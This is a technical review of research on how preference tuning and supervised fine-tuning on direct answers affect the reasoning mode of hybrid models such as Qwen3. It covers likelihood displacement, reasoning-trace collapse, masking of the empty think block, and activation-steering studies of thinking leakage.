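Apart from the one-sided pairs, these exceptions all depend on the training software counting the block as part of the answer. It might instead put the block in the prompt or leave it out. The table shows what each arrangement trains directly, assuming the loss covers only answer tokens.

| Position of the marker | DPO | SFT on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The text after an empty block | The text after an empty block |
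| In both answers, after a thinking-mode prompt | The text after an empty block | The same text, and the decision to leave the trace empty |
| Nowhere, after a thinking-mode prompt | Direct answers with no block, including their first word | The same kind of text, and the decision not to open a think tag |

With plain DPO, the first two arrangements give identical losses and gradients. With SFT, one of them doesn't train the choice of mode, while the other trains the model not to think.

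The arrangement without a marker is the least tidy. Suppose that the model gives an opening think tag 99.9 per cent of the probability at the start of its turn, and that the preferred answer begins with "Sure" and the rejected one with "The". The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. If $p$ is the list of those probabilities and $e_{\text{Sure}}$ is a list with 1 for "Sure" and 0 for everything else, SFT pushes the logits in the direction $e_{\text{Sure}} - p$. This raises "Sure" by nearly 1 and lowers the think tag by 0.999, so SFT acts strongly against thinking. In DPO the two answers contribute

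$$(e_{\text{Sure}} - p) - (e_{\text{The}} - p) = e_{\text{Sure}} - e_{\text{The}},$$

and the push on the think tag vanishes. "Sure" gains on "The" while both remain very unlikely.

This calculation assumes that training can change each logit independently. In a real model, an update changes internal states that affect every logit, so the think tag's probability may move in either direction. Adding a likelihood term to the loss would again push the tag's probability down.

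An engineer may not know which arrangement she has, because her training library may apply the chat template automatically. The widely used TRL library does this for conversational data. The opening example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* runs DPO on the hybrid Qwen3-0.6B with UltraFeedback, which is nearly the same as her experiment. To find out which arrangement she has, she would have to print a processed pair, look for the think tags, and check whether they come before or after the start of the answer.

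### How the thinking mode can change anyway

Removing the block from the loss does not isolate it from training. Let $z$ be a reasoning trace for some other prompt $x'$. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$ on a pair of direct answers, the trace's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x') \approx \eta\beta c\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rangle.$$

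The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two gradients. It is positive when the weight changes that favour the preferred answer over the rejected one also make the trace more likely. The same formula holds if $z$ is an opening think tag or an empty block. The formula follows from a first-order Taylor expansion, so it is reliable only for small steps. It does not give the size of the inner product in a hybrid model.

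The subtraction offers some protection because the features shared by two direct answers to the same prompt partly cancel here too. If the trace's gradient has an inner product of −40 with the preferred answer's gradient and −38 with the rejected answer's, SFT on the preferred answer changes the trace in proportion to −40 and DPO in proportion to −2. But a small difference in a consistent direction adds up over thousands of pairs. If annotators consistently preferred the more concise answer, the updates might eventually shorten the traces too.

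*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies this kind of influence by splitting the effect of an update into three factors: the model's current probabilities, the error the loss corrects, and a similarity between the trained text and the observed text, computed from gradients. In its introductory example, training a small handwritten-digit classifier on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits are similar by this measure.

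They then fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 examples from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's chat dataset. During SFT, the preferred answer to one prompt also became more likely as a reply to unrelated prompts. During DPO, rephrasings of preferred answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, though none of these rephrasings appeared in training. These experiments show that a preference update changes the probability of text outside its loss. None of them involved a switch between modes, and a rephrased chat answer is much closer to the training data than a long trace about a maths problem.

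One could measure the influence on the switch itself at a single token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies Ren and Sutherland's formula only to the first token of each reply, because calculating it for whole sequences is much more complex. That shortcut would suit Qwen3, which starts thinking with its first token.

A change in the switch could build up long before anyone notices it. A think tag with a probability of 99.9 per cent has log-odds of about 6.9. If tuning reduces the log-odds to 2.9, more than halfway to zero, the model still opens with the tag about 95 per cent of the time. If they fall to zero, it does so only half the time.

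Rejected answers may affect thinking mode more than usual when the preference data contains only direct answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of preferred and rejected answers in the DPO update. On prompts like those in training, preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final behaviour. On unfamiliar prompts, rejected answers accounted for most of it later in training. Thinking-mode prompts are unfamiliar to a model being trained on direct answers, but whether the finding extends to them is an open question.

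### Likelihood displacement

DPO often doesn't make the preferred answer more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls while the preferred answers become less likely on average. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which also widens when both fall and the rejected one falls further.

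Yuan and colleagues derived when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For one small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5, the preferred answer falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4, so the gap grows by 3. The more the two gradients overlap, the more pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the preferred one.

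In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries. Losses with an added likelihood term raised the log-probabilities of the preferred summaries. Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on pairs of sentiment labels. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred word gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words after the label, the preferred answer lost probability, and lost more when the shared ending was longer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on prompts outside the training data.

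The preferred answer can also lose probability when the two answers share no words. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the preferred word's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They attribute this to the vectors that a model uses to represent its output tokens. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

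The effect can be serious at full scale. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. This matters for a hybrid model because removing pairs does not train the empty block, whereas an SFT term may.

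### Where the probability goes

When the tracked answers all become less likely, something else must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland traced this shift to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and training pushes down only the rarest one. One large step on the logits, with a step size of 2, changes the probabilities to about 98, 1.9 and 0.02 per cent. The middle token loses most of its probability even though no training example involved it. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the token that was already most likely, and the effect is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely.

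They confirmed the prediction in their DPO runs. At each position in the preferred answers, they recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model currently ranked first. Over eight epochs the total rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probabilities of the other responses they tracked fell. The probability had moved to the continuations the model ranked highest, which need not be good answers. The effect will probably be strong in the engineer's case, since other models wrote most of the answers in public datasets and her model may assign many of them low probability. Pairs sampled from her own model should cause less squeezing.

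Nobody appears to have traced where the displaced probability goes in a hybrid model. If the empty block comes first, the calculation suggests that the probability goes to the model's most likely direct answer, because the squeeze acts on the tokens that could follow the block. On a hard problem, that answer might be a long worked solution, so tuning on short chat answers could conceivably make the model reason more in direct mode. If there is no marker, the most likely first token is the opening think tag. Plain DPO cancels the push on this tag, but APO-down pushes the rejected answer down with almost nothing to balance it, so it should make the tag more likely.

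Ren and Sutherland's own remedy could teach a hybrid model to skip its reasoning. They first fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's replies beat those of a model trained the standard way in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. But the extra stage is ordinary SFT, so if both answers to a thinking-mode prompt begin with an empty think block, each pair trains the model twice to skip its reasoning. The DPO that follows does nothing directly to undo this.

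## How reasoning traces disappear after fine-tuning on direct answers

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured how quickly SFT on direct answers can make a model skip its reasoning. They fine-tuned four open reasoning models on answers without traces and checked every 100 steps whether the models still reasoned before answering. They did not test DPO, so their results apply most directly to SFT on preferred answers, whether it replaces DPO or precedes it.

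### How to tell whether a trace has survived

Twist and colleagues used a program to split each output into a trace and an answer, and to sort the traces into four kinds:

- A valid trace is complete, has some content and ends clearly before the answer begins.
- An empty trace is just an empty think block.
- A missing trace is one the program cannot find at all.
- A truncated trace starts but never properly ends.

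The valid-trace rate, $v$, is the share of outputs with a valid trace. If $A_v$ is the accuracy of those outputs and $A_o$ the accuracy of the others, overall accuracy is

$$A = v A_v + (1-v) A_o.$$

If $v$ falls while $A_v$ stays high, the model still does well when it reasons, but it reasons less often. Twist and colleagues treat this pattern as the characteristic sign of reasoning-trace collapse. A high $A_v$ doesn't prove that the model would do equally well if it always reasoned, because it may have stopped reasoning on the harder problems first. A valid trace may also contain mistakes or have no influence on the answer.

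### Qwen3-8B after training on chemistry

The training set had 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer gave an explanation and then a result, without think tags. Twist and colleagues trained with LoRA for three passes through the data, about 2,000 steps, and averaged two runs. They tested the models on 256 questions each from held-out chemistry, GSM8K (school maths problems) and EvalPlus (short Python programs), with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per output.

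Qwen3-8B was the only hybrid among the four main models. Its template puts an empty block before an answer that has no trace, and training in that format gave these results:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces before | Valid traces after | Accuracy with a valid trace, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 28.9% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 0.0% | No valid traces |
| GSM8K | 95.3% | 79.5% | 98.4% | 60.2% | 98.4% |
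| EvalPlus | 65.6% | 67.4% | 93.8% | 92.0% | 73.2% |

On chemistry, the valid-trace rate fell to about 10 per cent by step 400, before the model had seen every training example once, and to zero by step 700. Accuracy nearly doubled to 54 per cent, so a developer who checked only the answers would have considered the training a success. Some of the gain came from avoiding unfinished traces, because 27 per cent of the chemistry outputs before training had truncated traces and none of those counted as correct. But the tuned model's accuracy was also higher than the 40 per cent the original model scored when it finished its trace.

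Nearly all of the 16-point loss on GSM8K appears to come from traces that never finished, rather than from skipped reasoning. After training, 21.7 per cent of outputs had an empty trace and 18.2 per cent a truncated one. Outputs with a valid trace contributed $0.602 \times 98.4 \approx 59.2$ points of accuracy. If the truncated outputs again scored nothing, the other 20.3 points came from the outputs with empty traces, which must have been right about 94 per cent of the time. School maths is easy enough for Qwen3-8B to answer directly, but skipping the trace would presumably reduce accuracy far more on a harder test such as AIME 2024.

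The traces that remained after training were still mostly sound. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 100 valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after, and it judged 94 of the earlier traces and 92 of the later ones correct.

Twist and colleagues also varied the conditions, mostly with a single run each:

- On a fresh sample of GSM8K questions, the valid-trace rate fell by 34 points, compared with 38 on the first sample.
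- A lower learning rate generally preserved traces for longer but taught the models less chemistry, and a higher one destroyed traces faster.
- The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its traces on chemistry.
- When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems instead, traces vanished on GSM8K and collapsed on chemistry too, but survived much better on EvalPlus. Training on code did the clearest damage on EvalPlus.

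The harm was therefore often greatest on prompts like those in the training data. Fine-tuning on a broad chat dataset might spread the harm across many subjects, or concentrate it on casual questions, where an engineer is least likely to look for it.

The collapse may look more abrupt than it was, because Twist and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely next token. If training raises the probability of skipping the trace on some prompt from 45 to 55 per cent, a model run this way goes from always reasoning on that prompt to never doing so. With random sampling, which most chat software uses, the share of responses with reasoning would fall from 55 to 45 per cent.

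### The format of the missing reasoning

Twist and colleagues trained every model in two formats, one with an empty block before each answer and one without. The table gives valid-trace rates in per cent, and an asterisk marks the format each model's template uses by default.

| Model | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, empty block | Chemistry, no block | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, empty block | GSM8K, no block |
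|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 0.0* | 0.0 | 98.4 | 60.2* | 96.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 | 61.5 | 59.2* | 99.6 | 79.7 | 44.9* |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 | 70.9 | 0.2* | 93.8 | 100.0 | 58.6* |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.4* |

The default format was often the worse choice. Qwen3-8B kept far more of its GSM8K reasoning traces when the training data had no thinking block than when it had an empty one, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept more with an empty block. The format made almost no difference for Nemotron-7B.

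On chemistry, Qwen3-8B copied the format of its training data. Its reasoning traces were all empty when the data included empty reasoning blocks, and all missing when it didn't. Nemotron-7B did the same. One would expect this if the loss on those opening tokens caused the collapse.

The GSM8K results suggest that hybrid models may be more prone than others to losing their reasoning traces. After fine-tuning on chemistry data with empty reasoning blocks, Qwen3-8B left 22 per cent of its GSM8K traces empty, while the other three models left none empty. Qwen3-8B, the only hybrid, had already learned to write empty blocks before answers of all kinds, so the chemistry data may have strengthened an existing behaviour that the other models would have had to learn. Twist and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one hybrid is too few to confirm it.

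Leaving out the block does not reliably prevent the collapse in Qwen3-8B either. The chemistry traces still disappeared, and when Twist and colleagues trained on maths and code data, leaving it out sometimes delayed or confined the collapse.

### Masking the empty block

Twist and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by masking the empty block, or leaving its tokens out of the loss. The model still reads the block before the answer, but training no longer directly raises the block's probability. They tested masking the block alone and masking it together with the user's prompt. With both masked, the loss covers only the answer, which has the same effect as putting the block in the prompt.

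The study compared masking with adding reasoning traces from a teacher model, GPT-5-mini. The teacher received each question with its answer and wrote a short summary of the steps between them. It produced usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples. The other 266 stayed in each model's default format.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which benefited from all three methods, and Olmo-3-7B, which benefited least. The standard runs used each model's default format.

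| Model and training | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 54.1% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, block masked | 42.8% | 81.4% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, block and prompt masked | 45.1% | 83.0% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, teacher traces | 50.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, standard | 19.9% | 59.2% | 41.4% | 44.9% |
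| Olmo-3-7B, block masked | 20.7% | 61.9% | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, block and prompt masked | 31.8% | 71.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, teacher traces | 10.9% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, masking completely prevented the damage on GSM8K. It seems to lower accuracy on chemistry by about ten points, but mostly because the masked models still reasoned and failed to finish 16 to 18 per cent of their traces. When they did finish, 53 to 54 per cent of their answers were right, about the same as for the model that had stopped reasoning. With masking, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B also kept nearly all their GSM8K traces, and 54 to 82 per cent of their chemistry outputs had valid traces. Llama-R1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K still fell, from 86 per cent before training to 72 and 78 per cent with the two kinds of masking.

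Olmo-3-7B failed differently, mostly by not closing its traces. Its template supplies the opening think tag, so the model starts inside a trace. A larger token limit would not have helped on GSM8K. In one standard run, 55 per cent of the GSM8K traces were truncated, but only 0.4 per cent of outputs reached the limit. The model ended the other truncated outputs early. On chemistry, nearly all the truncated outputs reached the limit.

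Teacher traces made this worse for Olmo-3-7B. Every teacher trace had a closing tag, yet after training on them the model left 79 per cent of its GSM8K traces unclosed in one run, even though it never reached the length limit. Twist and colleagues suggest that the new training may have interfered with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. After training on the same teacher data, the other three models produced valid traces on at least 98 per cent of chemistry questions. Adding traces to the training data may seem safe, but it could therefore do more harm than leaving the data unchanged.

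### How many direct examples it takes

About a tenth of the examples in the teacher-trace runs had no trace. Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its valid traces, even though those examples still had an empty block. A larger share of such examples seems to have seriously damaged a Cantonese version of the same model. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B's base model further on text about Hong Kong, then restored its chat abilities by adding the difference between Qwen's chat and base weights. They then ran SFT on 74,865 examples, after removing the traces from a quarter of them to preserve direct mode. Afterwards, the model produced no reasoning in 64.5 per cent of 243,400 sampled outputs, and its average score on a Cantonese benchmark fell from 69.5 to 49.0.

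Cheng and colleagues attribute the missing reasoning to the removed traces. They point out that the empty block is short and almost completely predictable, so the model can easily lower its loss by learning to write it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model without removing any traces, and only 13.2 per cent of its outputs lacked reasoning. But that model came from a thinking-only version of Qwen3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing traces. Many of the Cantonese traces were also very short, which may have taught both models to reason less.

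*Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) reports harm from far fewer direct examples. Adding them to Qwen3-8B's training data shortened its AIME 2024 outputs from 7,961 to 1,642 tokens and cut accuracy from 76.6 to 43.3 per cent. Accuracy fell even when direct examples made up only 1 per cent of the data. These figures don't measure whether the shorter outputs had a valid trace, an empty one or none. Together, the three results suggest that the format, the quality of the remaining traces and the training settings matter at least as much as the proportion of direct examples.

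### Traces that never close and reasoning in the wrong place

In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel frame and rank its storeys by how much each deforms under a sideways load. The training answers contained only the rankings. When the researchers turned on thinking mode afterwards, every output ran to the token limit without closing its reasoning trace.

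Judging how much of this was due to the training requires the original model's result at the same token limit. *OraclePhys* reports a 768-token cap for its reinforcement learning runs with thinking. If the tuned model was tested with a similar cap, the original Qwen3-8B might have hit it too, since its traces are often much longer.

Li and colleagues repaired the thinking mode by fine-tuning the model on 4,000 program-written traces. Each trace had about 170 tokens and gave some lines of evidence about the frame, a verdict on which storey deforms most, and the answer. Afterwards every trace closed, but accuracy in direct mode fell from 74.7 to 67.3 per cent on 150 test frames. Turning thinking on in the repaired model raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which could easily be chance. The model had learned to write a short template, and there was no clear sign that writing it improved the answers.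 The repair was still a complete success by Twist and colleagues' measure, because every trace was valid.

In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 2,000 examples to judge whether a maths tutor had spotted a student's mistake, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "To some extent". In direct mode, training raised the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it assigned the three labels, from 0.62 to 0.72. In thinking mode, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.22. When they read the outputs, they found an empty trace followed by a solution to the maths problem instead of a label. Before training, the model in thinking mode had failed to give a usable label only 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

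Adding 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data brought the thinking-mode score back to 0.72. It is unclear why, since the added examples were also labelled tutor replies. *GRADE* does not report whether the traces returned. The recovered score equals the direct-mode score without the extra data, as would be expected if the model now skipped its trace and gave the label immediately.

Cheng and colleagues saw something similar in their Cantonese model, which sometimes closed an empty reasoning block and then worked through the problem in its answer. The model can still reason, but it does so in the wrong place, so software that normally hides the trace would show all of the reasoning to users. They considered this easier to repair than a loss of the ability to reason.

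A milder sign of trouble is that a model scores worse with thinking on than with it off. *Omne-R1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer questions that require several linked facts. On the hardest questions, the LoRA version scored 60.0 per cent with thinking off and 47.2 per cent with it on. The version with all weights trained showed a similar gap. With thinking on, both versions still scored much higher than the original model, which scored 15.6 per cent. Without counts of valid traces, we can't tell whether the tuned models reasoned badly or failed to finish.

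*OraclePhys* used a learning rate ten times as high as the one in Twist and colleagues' main runs, and *GRADE*'s was twenty times as high. Learning rate affected the collapse in Twist and colleagues' tests, so the higher rates may partly explain why the thinking mode broke so completely.

### What should carry over to DPO

Plain DPO should not directly teach the model to leave its reasoning traces empty or missing, because an opening shared by both answers cancels out of the loss. An engineer who trains Qwen3-8B this way therefore has little reason to expect the fall to zero that Twist and colleagues saw on chemistry. The risk would return if the engineer added an SFT term or ran SFT first, and the SFT loss included the empty block.

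Their masked runs are a better guide to plain DPO, because in both cases the block isn't trained directly and is affected only through shared weights. The effect was small for Qwen3-8B, whose valid-trace rate stayed above 99 per cent on GSM8K and rose on chemistry. But the comparison is imperfect, because DPO can also move probability to text that appears in neither answer. Masking the block also doesn't always protect the trace, as the Olmo-3-7B results show. With DPO, truncated traces therefore seem a more likely problem than empty ones, and a developer who checked only for empty blocks would miss them.

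Cheng and colleagues used DPO to repair their Cantonese models, training on pairs of outputs that differed in their reasoning. They sampled four outputs per prompt from each damaged model and had another language model score them, partly on the completeness and language of the reasoning. They paired a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one. The smaller model left its trace empty on six of eight test prompts before DPO and on none afterwards. Its benchmark score rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost. The larger model had a different fault: it often repeated itself inside the trace until it ran out of tokens. DPO reduced the share of its benchmark outputs with an unclosed trace from 24.4 to 11.6 per cent.

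DPO can also teach a model not to reason. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) trains a model that turns questions into database queries. When the model answers a question correctly without reasoning in all 16 samples, the DPO data labels an answer without reasoning as preferred, to discourage unnecessary thinking.

These tests applied DPO to pairs that contain reasoning, and no published study seems to report valid-trace rates before and after DPO on pairs of direct answers. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It trained Qwen3-4B only in direct mode by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. With thinking turned back on, the two trained versions scored 64.0 and 64.2 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 67.4 per cent for the original. They would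 probably have scored much lower if they had lost most of their traces.

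## What training the direct mode alone does to both modes

Reinforcement learning in direct mode leaves thinking mode largely intact, but it can make direct mode behave much more like thinking mode. As accuracy rises, the model starts to reason at length in its visible answers (thinking leakage). In autumn 2026, two research groups altered models' weights and internal states to test whether this leakage causes the gain in accuracy. Both groups trained on maths problems without DPO, so their results apply only indirectly to the engineer's chat data.

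### Direct answers during training

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models with GRPO in direct mode. Each model wrote five answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones, regardless of length or style. The researchers tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two answers per problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, except that the last row gives length and word count as ranges across the three models.

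| Mode | Accuracy | Average length | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 17% | 2,700 tokens | 1.3 |
| Direct, after 67 steps | 43% | 7,200 tokens | 13 |
| Thinking, before training | 74% | 16,000–18,000 tokens | 120–130 |

The two smaller models changed in the same direction, but less.

Zhu and colleagues also used the original model to measure how closely the answers resembled reasoning traces. They calculated each answer's probability under that model twice, once after an opening think tag and once after an empty think block. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more the answer resembles a trace. By this measure, answers from the trained Qwen3-8B were more trace-like than the original's direct answers in 94 per cent of comparisons.

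Training also shifted the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same answers in both modes and averaged its activations in each. The difference between the two averages is a direction from direct mode to thinking mode. When the trained model read these answers in direct mode, its activations had moved 56 per cent of the way along this direction. They had moved about as far in other directions, so training did more than shift the model towards thinking mode.

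So far, this shows only a resemblance, since a model that had learned better ways to solve problems might also write longer and more careful answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the model's weights, its activations and the parts that process the empty think block.

### Scaling the weight change

Training changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. If adding $\Delta W$ moves the model towards thinking mode, adding a larger multiple of it should move the model further. Zhu and colleagues tested models with the weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ for different values of $c$, without further training. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B in direct mode.

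| Factor $c$ | Accuracy | Average length | Answers with a closing think tag | Answers finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 tokens | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 tokens | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 tokens | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 tokens | 51% | 82% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 tokens | 41% | 34% |

The closing tags are the best evidence here. The original model never wrote a closing tag of its own in 1,260 direct answers. When a scaled model wrote one, it did so exactly once and without having opened a trace. The tag typically came 91 per cent of the way through the output, close to the 92 per cent point where the original model closes its trace in thinking mode. The scaled model then gave a final answer, which most often began with the same words as the original model's final answers in thinking mode.

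None of the scaled models beat the original model's accuracy of 74 per cent in thinking mode, as one would expect if training had only made existing abilities easier to use. This is weaker evidence, though, because the limit of about 32,000 tokens may also have kept accuracy down. With $c = 3$, 18 per cent of the answers reached that limit before they finished.

### Swapping activations between models

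Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the gain depends on the part of the activations that separates the two modes. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, a token's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Using only the original model and training problems, they found eight directions in this space that capture much of the difference between the modes.

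While the trained model wrote an answer, the original model read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's position along the eight directions with the original's. This undoes what training changed in that small part of the activations and leaves the rest alone.

When the trained model wrote the answers with the original model's positions along the eight directions, its accuracy fell from 41.1 to 24.4 per cent. The original model scored 18.9 per cent, so the swap removed 75 per cent of the gain from training. It also cut the average answer from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. In the opposite test, the original model used the trained model's positions, and its accuracy rose to 30.0 per cent, half of the gain.

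For comparison, the researchers swapped the eight directions along which direct-mode activations vary most overall. This removed 22 per cent of the gain and transferred 25 per cent. Swapping eight random directions had little effect. The percentages are imprecise, because each accuracy comes from only 180 answers and a one-point change in accuracy shifts the share of the gain by 4.5 points. But the difference between removing 75 per cent and removing 22 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance.

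### The attention heads that read the empty block

The empty think block can influence an answer only through attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. About nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads give the block less than 1 per cent of their attention, and only seven heads give it 10 per cent or more.

Zhu and colleagues cut some of these connections while the original model processed existing direct answers. When no head could attend to the block, the activations moved all the way to thinking mode and slightly beyond. Cutting off only the 58 heads that attend most to the block moved them 78 per cent of the way, while cutting off 58 random heads moved them 3 per cent. A small group of heads is therefore mainly responsible for keeping the model in direct mode.

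To test whether training acts through the same heads, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. A single head reproduced 44 per cent of the shift that training had caused. That head and the next two most influential were all among the heads that attend most to the empty block. Training in direct mode therefore seems to weaken the signal not to think. The researchers measured activations on existing text, so the tests show where the change occurs but not how much of the accuracy gain it explains.

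### Steering along one direction

Liu and Honavar estimated how much of the gain depends on leakage, using more kinds of training and a second model family. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in direct mode with GRPO, SFT or self-distillation. SFT trained the models to write long reasoning traces as visible answers, so it teaches leakage almost directly. Each accuracy figure is based on 16 answers to each of 120 competition problems, so it is much more precise than the figures from Zhu and colleagues.

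Liu and Honavar used a single direction at layer 20. To find it, they averaged the activations over the text that the original model wrote in each mode and took the difference. Zhu and colleagues had compared the two modes on identical text, so only Liu and Honavar's direction includes differences in what the model writes in each mode. This may be one reason why it accounts for more of the gain than Zhu and colleagues' single average direction, which removed only 22 per cent when they swapped it alone.

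Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations at every token the model generates. Adding twice the normal gap between the modes raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy in direct mode from 17.8 to 45.1 per cent. The best trained version scored 47.2 per cent, and the untrained model scored 55.7 per cent with thinking on. Across the three models, steering alone achieved 92 to 110 per cent of the best gain from training.

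Steering is a less efficient way to get this result, though. The steered Qwen3-8B averaged 14,587 tokens per answer, compared with 9,293 for the trained model. Training may have taught the model to use its existing reasoning more efficiently, which is useful even if the reasoning is not new.

### How much of the gain depends on leakage

Liu and Honavar also ran the test in reverse. They measured how far training had moved each model along the direction and subtracted that amount while the model wrote its answers, which they call counter-steering. If $A_{\text{trained}}$ is the trained model's accuracy in direct mode, $A_{\text{counter}}$ its accuracy with counter-steering and $A_{\text{base}}$ the original model's accuracy, the leakage ratio is

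$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{counter}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Counter-steering reduced the best Qwen3-8B model's score from 47.2 to 34.9 per cent, a ratio of $12.3 / 29.4 \approx 0.42$. Nine trained versions of the three models had clearly improved and moved towards thinking mode, with ratios from 0.42 to 0.79.

A method can have a high ratio without more leakage than other methods. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO, SFT and self-distillation each gained 12 to 15 points that disappeared under counter-steering. The gains that remained varied more, at 17 points for GRPO, 9 for SFT and 3 for self-distillation. Self-distillation has the highest ratio mainly because its remaining gain was so small. The remaining points may not all reflect new ability, since counter-steering along a single direction at one layer may miss some of the leakage.

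Counter-steering might also lower accuracy by damaging the model. It does cause more repetition, but 91 per cent of the accuracy loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally. They also tried subtracting the change along other directions. This is a poor control for the Qwen models, because training had barely moved them along those directions, leaving almost nothing to subtract. It is a better control for MiniCPM, which training had moved about half as far along a direction associated with clean final solutions as along the thinking direction. Subtracting that movement did not reduce MiniCPM's accuracy.

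Counter-steering also lowers the accuracy of the original models, which have no training to undo. The drop is roughly a third to a half as large as in the tuned models for the same distance. Wang and colleagues found that direct mode contains some reasoning before any tuning, so counter-steering may lower accuracy by suppressing that reasoning. The method may also lower accuracy in general, in which case the leakage ratios are somewhat too high.

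### What happens to the thinking mode

The two modes end up closer together, and almost all of the movement is in one mode. Liu and Honavar recalculated each mode's average activations after 200 and 500 steps of GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The table shows how far each mode had moved, as a share of the original gap between them.

| Training steps | Direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53.2% | 5.8% |
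| 500 | 66.2% | 10.2% |

The two modes share weights, but training may affect thinking mode less because it mostly changes how the model responds to the empty block, which is absent in thinking mode. The attention-head results suggest this explanation, but neither group tested it.

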